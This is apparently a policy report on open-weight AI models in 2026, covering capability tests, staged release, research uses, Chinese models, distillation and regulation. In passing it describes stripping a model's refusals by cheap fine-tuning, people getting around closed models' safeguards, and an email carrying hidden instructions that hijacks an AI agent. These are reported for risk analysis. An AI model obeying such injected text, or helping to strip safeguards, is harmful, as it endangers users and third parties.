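AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December the Kimi model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. AISI concludes that the lag between open and closed models has stayed about the same while openly available models have become more capable. Closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's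 hardest network, but Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest one AISI had built.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare if they can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider about as strong as Mythos at building attacks.

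How much this helped depends on how many of the flaws software makers fixed in that time and how quickly users installed the updates. The patch gap, the delay between a fix's release and its installation, makes the task harder because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it corrects.

### Testing the worst case in biology

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also examined whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

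Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and let it search the web. Then they compared it with three open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse harmful requests.

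The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it had not reached "High" capability. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk minimal.

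The choice of H₀ affects this conclusion in both directions. The researchers didn't give the other open models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss's addition look larger than it was. But they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, which makes the addition look smaller, because real attackers would have had to get past o3's safeguards.

Their training data was also limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless questions to measure knowledge and problem-solving, so they can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

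The result is more than a year old. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in other areas, some may have reached that level in 2026. There is little public evidence of this because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

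CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This shows how the model behaves as Z.ai published it, but not what someone could train it to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that even developers who want to test the worst case have no settled method.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

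Since people can undo a model's refusals, a developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable protections, and they cite studies in which it did not harm performance on unrelated tasks. It could still harm performance on related tasks, since a model that has seen less about dangerous viruses might be less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

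OpenAI's experience suggests that modest cuts to training data achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the cut. Halving a dataset probably leaves most of its facts in place, because many documents repeat them. Filtering out specific hazardous material is a different approach, but Tse and colleagues say researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities.

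A filtered model can also use dangerous information from a document the user supplies or from a web search. This is a serious limitation, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their altered model to web search and the removal of refusals.

Filtering seems less promising for cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps people fix flaws and exploit them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding flaws.

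### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights while selected outsiders test the model. Tse and colleagues include this in a three-zone system. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights because the risk would be acceptable even if someone altered the model. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

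They would set stricter limits for open models than for equally capable closed ones, because an open developer has fewer ways to respond after release. They would also require the most testing, including an outside audit, for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

This is a sensible way to organise the decision, but it depends on knowing what an altered model could do, which researchers still can't estimate reliably. Tse and colleagues also leave the limits to be judged from the model's abilities, its likely users and how well society could cope, taken together. A developer that wants to publish its model therefore has a lot of room to decide that the risk is acceptable.

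Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example of staged release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access and published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

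The two-week delay was short. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, and the defenders who used Mythos Preview had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Tse and colleagues describe the GLM-5.3 release but don't say what the partners found or what Z.ai changed as a result. The delay may have helped the partners find and fix some flaws, but it did not permanently limit who could use the model. By the end of October, Ament and colleagues had used GLM-5.3 to break into Firefox.

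## What do open weights allow that access through a company's servers does not?

Once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it could no longer decide who used the model or how. Most of the benefits of open weights come from this loss of control. Researchers can examine and change a model without asking its developer, users can keep their data on their own machines, and nobody can take their copies away. The evidence is strongest for the benefits to research. Open models probably also hold down the prices of closed ones, but their effect is hard to separate from that of competition among closed developers.

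### Research

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined which researchers needed a model's weights and which could have used an API. For each of eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of the 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights, or 242 after removing 16 duplicates.

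Miller and colleagues then reviewed 195 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. In the 129 that used one of these closed models, the researchers prompted it, sending it text and studying the replies, and none fine-tuned it. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's API.

| What researchers did with the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
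|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | 67% | In a limited way |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% | In a very limited way |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continued its general training on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combined it with another model | 8% | No |
| Tested how it ran on different hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompted it | Not counted | Yes |

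The counts show that researchers used weights in many ways that no API supported. They aren't a measure of how much AI research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues discarded papers that only prompted an open model, leaving only papers that needed the weights.

In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to test a method that lets models process long texts with less memory and computation. More than 2,000 later papers cite their paper, and at least seven other papers in the CSET sample used the method. Researchers in Singapore found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that mattered most for refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models harder to trick into complying. Attackers can also use access to the weights to remove a model's refusals.

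As of June 2025, OpenAI's API accepted up to 512 megabytes of fine-tuning data unless a customer arranged for more. It offered three training methods and did not let customers see what changed inside the model. OpenAI sets these limits and changed them during the CSET study. It halved the data limit from one gigabyte but added a method that trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Many researchers in the sample had needed weights to use that method, so some of their work might now be possible through the API.

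Researchers also need to repeat one another's experiments. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance on this test changed by as much as 60% from the March 2023 version to the June one. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so a researcher can't tell whether a result came from the model or from one of these additions. Someone with the weights can run the model without these additions and keep it unchanged.

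Michaelov and colleagues think closed models are good enough for showing that something is possible, or for producing answers that researchers can check themselves. A researcher who has a model's weights may still need its training data to find out which data caused a behaviour. Tse and colleagues accept that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone.

The main drawback of open models for researchers is that the best models are closed. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) says that open models are "not an equivalent substitute for frontier models" in theoretical physics, and warns that institutions would put physicists at a disadvantage by making them use only open models. It estimates that open models are six months to a year behind, a rule of thumb that is longer than most measured estimates.

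The gap in capability between open and closed models matters most to people who use a model as a tool. Someone who studies how language models work can learn a lot from a weaker model. But a safety researcher who finds a way to detect deception in an open model still has to find out whether the method works on a stronger closed model, and may need the developer's help.

### Privacy and control

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send data to its developer. This is valuable to a hospital with patient records, or to a fund whose questions could reveal its next trade. One group in the CSET sample built SkinGPT-4, a system for diagnosing skin diseases, by combining an open language model with one that processes images. Miller and colleagues see such systems as an alternative where privacy rules make it hard to send medical data to an API.

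Running the model locally protects the data from the developer, but not from a hacker who breaks into the user's own network. A small clinic may guard its machines less well than a large AI company. An outage at OpenAI won't affect a clinic that runs its own model, but the clinic has to fix its own breakdowns.

The user also controls when the model changes, although keeping an old version usable takes some care. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copy in case the original disappears, and to record their hardware and software, because these can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

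Cost is the strongest objection to running an open model in-house. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that running a model with 70 billion weights on a machine with eight powerful chips costs about $15,000 a month. At the average price of closed models in summer 2025, the same money would buy about 8 billion tokens of input. A fund that reads 300 annual reports a month needs only 45 million tokens, which would cost $84. Running the model in-house would make sense for that fund only if privacy were worth nearly $15,000 a month to it.

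Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Most of those in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and Miller and colleagues say that one chip or a small cluster could run them. The user still has to know how to set up and maintain the model. Paying another company to host it would avoid most of this work, but that company would receive the user's data.

### Competition

An open model can lower the price of closed ones even if few customers switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* attributes this to bargaining, because a closed developer has to offer better terms when its customers have a credible alternative. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a pricing model by Alex Smolin and colleagues that predicts who would benefit. It predicts that customers who place a low value on AI move to the cheap open model, while those who value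 it highly stay with the closed one. The closed developer therefore lowers prices mainly for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looked for a change of trend in 60 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found the sharpest one in May 2024, when DeepSeek began selling access to its open V2 model at 14 cents per million input tokens. But OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4, so competition between closed developers or better technology could explain the change just as well. Du's p-value of 0.005 also overstates the evidence, because the test assumes a date chosen beforehand and Du picked the date with the strongest break.

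*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell suddenly for closed models with middling scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Prices for open models with similar scores did not, which suggests that closed developers were responding to competition and not just to cheaper technology, though that competition may have come from other closed developers.

The effect seems weaker for the most expensive models, whose prices show no steady decline in Du's data. But Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a top model that became cheap enough would drop out of the top tier. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, also suggests that the effect is weaker for expensive models. It found that cheaper models were used only slightly more, and it concludes that closed developers can still charge high prices for work that customers consider critical.

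Critics say cheap models do little to reduce the power of large technology companies. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that only a few companies have the computing power to train large models and run them for millions of customers, and that publishing weights doesn't change this. In their view, companies also use openness to set technical standards, benefit from volunteers' work and argue for exemptions from regulation. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024) develops the same critique.

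MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* reports a similar argument by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. They name six things a company needs besides the model: computing power for training, hardware for running models, private data, ways to measure performance, safety expertise, and the information a large user base provides. A start-up with free weights may have to rent several of these from larger competitors.

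Nvidia, for example, could gain power from openness. It dominates the market for AI chips and publishes its own models. *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company spent $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says free AI will increase demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). If he is right, open models could make AI developers compete harder while strengthening the company that supplies most of them with chips.

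Openness might also keep competitors out of the market for models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which an established developer can sometimes make its AI model so open that a rival can't profitably enter, and then charge a monopoly price. This works only if the rival's entry costs are fairly high and the developer can still charge for an open model. The second condition is doubtful for fully downloadable weights, since any host can offer the same model for less.

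Du's figures on market share suggest that competition among model developers has increased. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The four largest developers still had 81% of the market, down from about 95%. Some of the change came from closed competitors, and the figures don't show that the markets for chips or cloud computing have become less concentrated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise finds that open models put pressure mainly on the sale of models. A company that also has private data and a large customer base is less exposed than one that sells little besides access to a model.

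### National independence

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

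Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American companies again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls nearly three weeks after the original order, once Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards. The episode drew attention in other countries, including Canada, to control over AI (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, 2026).

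The American government could not have done this to people who had already downloaded a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that once weights are published, export controls can still work at only a few points. A developer's own rules are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence forbade.

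A country can also adapt an open model to its own needs. Researchers in the CSET sample trained GPT-2 further on a large amount of Spanish text, and Llama 2 on Chinese instructions, because AI models handled both languages poorly at the time. Building a comparable model from scratch would have cost far more.

This independence lasts only as long as the downloaded model is good enough. A government that wants a better one has to train it or wait for someone else to publish it. Azoulay and colleagues warned that Meta could change its terms for Llama, much as Google had tightened access to its Android phone software. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, people who had built on Llama could keep using the old versions, but until August they had to turn to other developers for a newer open model.

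Several developers now publish strong models, so a country needn't rely on any one of them. It still needs chips, and it needs at least one developer to keep publishing. Huang says open models "enable sovereignty", but a country that runs them on Nvidia's chips relies on a foreign supplier whenever it wants to expand. It is safer than Anthropic's customers were, though, because it can keep using the chips and weights it already has.

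### What better access could supply

Closed developers could provide many of the research benefits without publishing weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that developers let researchers choose an exact version of a model and promise to keep it available long enough for others to repeat the work. In March 2026 they knew of no company that did so. Developers could also offer the model without hidden instructions and filters.

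Outside experts who test a model for dangerous abilities need more than an ordinary customer does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between their access to the model, the information they get about it and the time they have to test it. A developer can vary all three, for instance by giving a trusted team a version that doesn't refuse requests, explaining how it trained the model and allowing two months for the work.

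Even research on a model's internal workings doesn't require a public release. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only approved researchers download the riskiest models, or having them work in a controlled environment where they never handle the weights directly. Downloaded weights could easily leak, as the original Llama's did about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. A controlled environment is safer, but the developer has to build the tools and decide which experiments to permit.

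Developers have reason to limit this kind of access because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it could expose trade secrets and reduce revenue. A developer can also change the terms halfway through a project, or turn away a researcher who wants to check its claims. With open weights, researchers don't need the developer's approval.

Better access would do less for competition, because a closed developer controls who may sell its model and can keep the price the same everywhere. The developer could promise customers privacy and stable prices in a contract, and that would probably be enough for many of them. But a contract with Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, because the government ordered access cut off.

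## Is reliance on Chinese open-weight models a security risk?

Yes, but how serious the risk is depends mostly on how a company runs the model. Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, so it doesn't have to send customers' messages to China. Hosting the model in the United States doesn't correct biased answers or insecure code, though, and Alibaba could still choose not to publish the next version. Testers have found security weaknesses in some Chinese models, but their results don't show that a developer planted them.

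### How Chinese developers took the lead

Many Chinese companies publish weights. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, they concentrated on models that need relatively little computing power and customers can adapt to many uses. This suited companies with limited access to American chips. The Chinese government supported them. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that the government puts widespread use of Chinese systems abroad ahead of having the most powerful model.

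Chinese labs had little American competition in open models. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they released the largest and most capable open model nearly every month from January to August 2026.

It is harder to say how many American companies use these models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) draws on the spending of businesses that use Ramp's payment services. In June, 5.8% of those that bought any AI paid for a platform offering many models, including open and Chinese ones, up from 4.5% in January. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they seem to be adding cheaper models more than replacing expensive ones. Ramp calls this an imperfect proxy. Some of these businesses may use only American models on the platforms, and a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines wouldn't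 appear in the data.

Menlo Ventures estimated in November that 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese models, including 61% to Kimi, while 7% went to Meta's Llama. *美国政府要禁中国开源AI，硅谷小企业该咋活下去啊？* (智能生活手册, 2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reported the estimate. Open models account for only part of what companies spend on AI.

Some well-known products now contain Chinese models. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review it used to do with Claude, and that the legal technology company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3.

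### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report with five findings. They had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The first is that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen note that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models in the past year (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). Downloads are a poor measure of use because one copy may serve millions of customers and another may never run.

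The three companies, which the chairmen call "illustrative, not exhaustive", provide better evidence. Airbnb's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so the total could be as little as $125,000. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures can miss even heavy use.

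The report attributes the adoption of Chinese models to their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen accept that no American developer yet offers the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that a small American model cost about 35% less than DeepSeek's best for comparable results. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI acknowledged limits to the comparison.

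The third finding is that much of China's apparent progress comes from American models. This finding relies heavily on a September advisory from US security agencies about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The chairmen also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs, which would mean that American companies willingly sold some of the help China received.

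Fourth, the chairmen argue that China publishes weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. They also point to state funds and subsidised computing that help developers keep operating despite heavy losses.

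This is good evidence that the government wants influence, but weaker evidence that this aim explains the low prices. According to figures Nolan cites, DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 on revenue of 475 million, yet its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%. DeepSeek was evidently charging well above the direct cost of answering each request. That margin excludes research costs, and subsidised computing could have raised it.

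The last finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

Their most alarming example comes from South Korea, where hackers broke into several of the largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence about misuse, but it has little to do with reliance. A bank that had never used a Chinese model would have been just as exposed, and attackers could still use DeepSeek if American companies stopped using it.

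### Four different risks

People often discuss the following risks together, but they call for different precautions.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Does running the weights on American servers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | A Chinese company or the state reads users' queries | Yes, a great deal |
| Hidden or biased behaviour | The model gives slanted answers or writes flawed code | No |
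| Weak safeguards | The model follows an attacker's instructions | Only if the operator adds protections |
| Dependence | The developer stops publishing weights or changes its terms | It can keep the current version |

The strongest evidence of data exposure concerns DeepSeek's own website and app. In 2025, the House Select Committee on China called them a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. The committee also found that DeepSeek sent user data through China Mobile, a state-controlled telecom company, according to Calcalist. In their 2026 report, the chairmen accept that running a downloaded model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

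Biased behaviour is harder to rule out because it stays with the weights. CAISI's 2025 tests found censorship and security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An investment fund might notice the censorship when a model refuses to answer questions about Chinese companies. Insecure code would be more dangerous because a user might not notice it. The model's developer could have caused it deliberately, or it could be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects.

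Defenders of open weights reply that anyone can inspect them. A company that downloads a model can run as many tests as it likes on a copy that doesn't change. But nobody can read through trillions of weights for a hidden instruction the way a programmer reads source code. The company has to try many prompts and watch what the model does, and it may never try the one that triggers the flaw.

The chairmen warn that products built on a Chinese model inherit its behaviour. Some of that behaviour probably does carry over, but further training can change a model a great deal. It can, for example, cheaply remove a model's refusals. Harvey or Anysphere would have to test its own finished model to find out which of the original behaviour remained.

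Weak safeguards can endanger the user as well as other people. For example, an email with hidden instructions to forward confidential files can hijack an AI agent that reads a company's messages. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to such hijacking than leading American ones. Hosting the model locally offers little protection if the agent can still send messages to the outside world, so the operator has to restrict what the agent can read and do.

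CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes that model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the researchers switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models for that test. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and the difference in what an ordinary user could get them to do is probably larger. Much of this risk applies to open weights in general, because people can also remove the refusals from an American open model.

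### What if China stops publishing?

*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said new Chinese rules might be imminent. The House chairmen also mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

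Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less certain than Fedasiuk that China will restrict the release of weights. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and sharing in a July speech, which some observers took as a promise to keep publishing weights. But Xi also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the restriction Fedasiuk expected had not stopped the leading Chinese developer by then.

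Developers could also ask for more money without closing their models. Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to Nolan. The House report says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Meta sets a similar condition for Llama.

A company that already has the weights could keep using them until it needed a better model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A company with fewer engineers might need longer.

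### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

The basic method is for a developer to send a stronger model many questions, save the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens this way, including the models' step-by-step reasoning. To get around American developers' bans on users in China, the companies allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. If one route was blocked, their software automatically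 tried another.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to its scale and to the breach of American companies' terms of use. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). That defence doesn't answer the complaint about disguised accounts.

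The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. The documents are strong evidence that distillation is widespread, but they can't show how good the models would have been without it.

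The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July. The US government's order kept most customers from using Fable 5 for nearly three of the roughly five weeks in between. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but they are unlikely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do, although the agencies say Moonshot also distilled many older models.

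A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without them. Only the Chinese developers are well placed to do that, and they have little reason to publish the result.

Distillation doesn't by itself make a model unsafe to use. It matters to users mainly because Chinese models might improve more slowly if American companies managed to stop it. Trying to stop it could also affect customers of closed models. The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to anyone they suspect of distillation. An investment fund that sends thousands of similar questions about annual reports might look suspicious, and could then get worse answers without knowing it.

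### Who would pay for a ban?

In July 2026, nearly 200 American startups and other technology companies urged the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta soon sent their own letters against regulating open models too early, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

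All of these companies have a financial interest in the outcome, and the number of startups that would fail is a guess. Some small firms could still face a heavy burden. The Sina Finance column describes a San Francisco startup with just over 20 employees that cut its costs by about 95% by moving from closed American models to open Chinese ones. Moving back would multiply its bill by about 20. A large company could afford the increase more easily and has engineers to manage the change.

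Ramp's figures suggest that a ban would have little effect on most businesses, since few use the platforms that offer these models and nearly all of those that do already have an American supplier. It would mainly affect the heaviest users of AI. In June, the median business on these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI buyer.

The House chairmen's main proposals are narrower than the ban the startups feared. The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop competitive open models of its own. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a list that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model.

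## What have governments done, and what rules are proposed?

As of December 2026, developers in the United States, the European Union and China are still allowed to publish the weights of their models, though Chinese developers have to register some releases first. EU law requires the developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce their risks, whether or not the weights are open. The United States has no federal law on publishing weights, but several proposals in Congress could affect the practice. A government can stop domestic developers from publishing weights, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. To limit a foreign model, it has to regulate the domestic companies that host or use it.

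### The United States

The federal government has mostly favoured open weights. In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on them. Withers (2024) suggested in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind, but on Nagle and Yue's measure, the lag halved over the following year. In July 2024, NTIA recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence of the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

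The Biden administration followed this advice in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but excluded open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers and calls for start-ups and academics to have better access to computing power. In September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

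California nearly adopted stricter rules. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from some altered copies. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cited it as an example of a proposal to limit the distribution of open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

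The law California passed a year later, Senate Bill 53, is milder. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing them. The revenue threshold exempts some important developers from the planning requirement, such as DeepSeek, whose revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was only about $70 million. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

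Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It would probably affect open weights most, since publishing them is a form of release.
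- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, so an open developer would have to worry mainly about the power to block a model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could raise objections before publication. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

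All three could presumably stop an American developer from publishing a new model, but they would do little about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Unless the model is open, they must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model.

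To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users, so Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify. The newer Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate separately would probably fail for the same reason.

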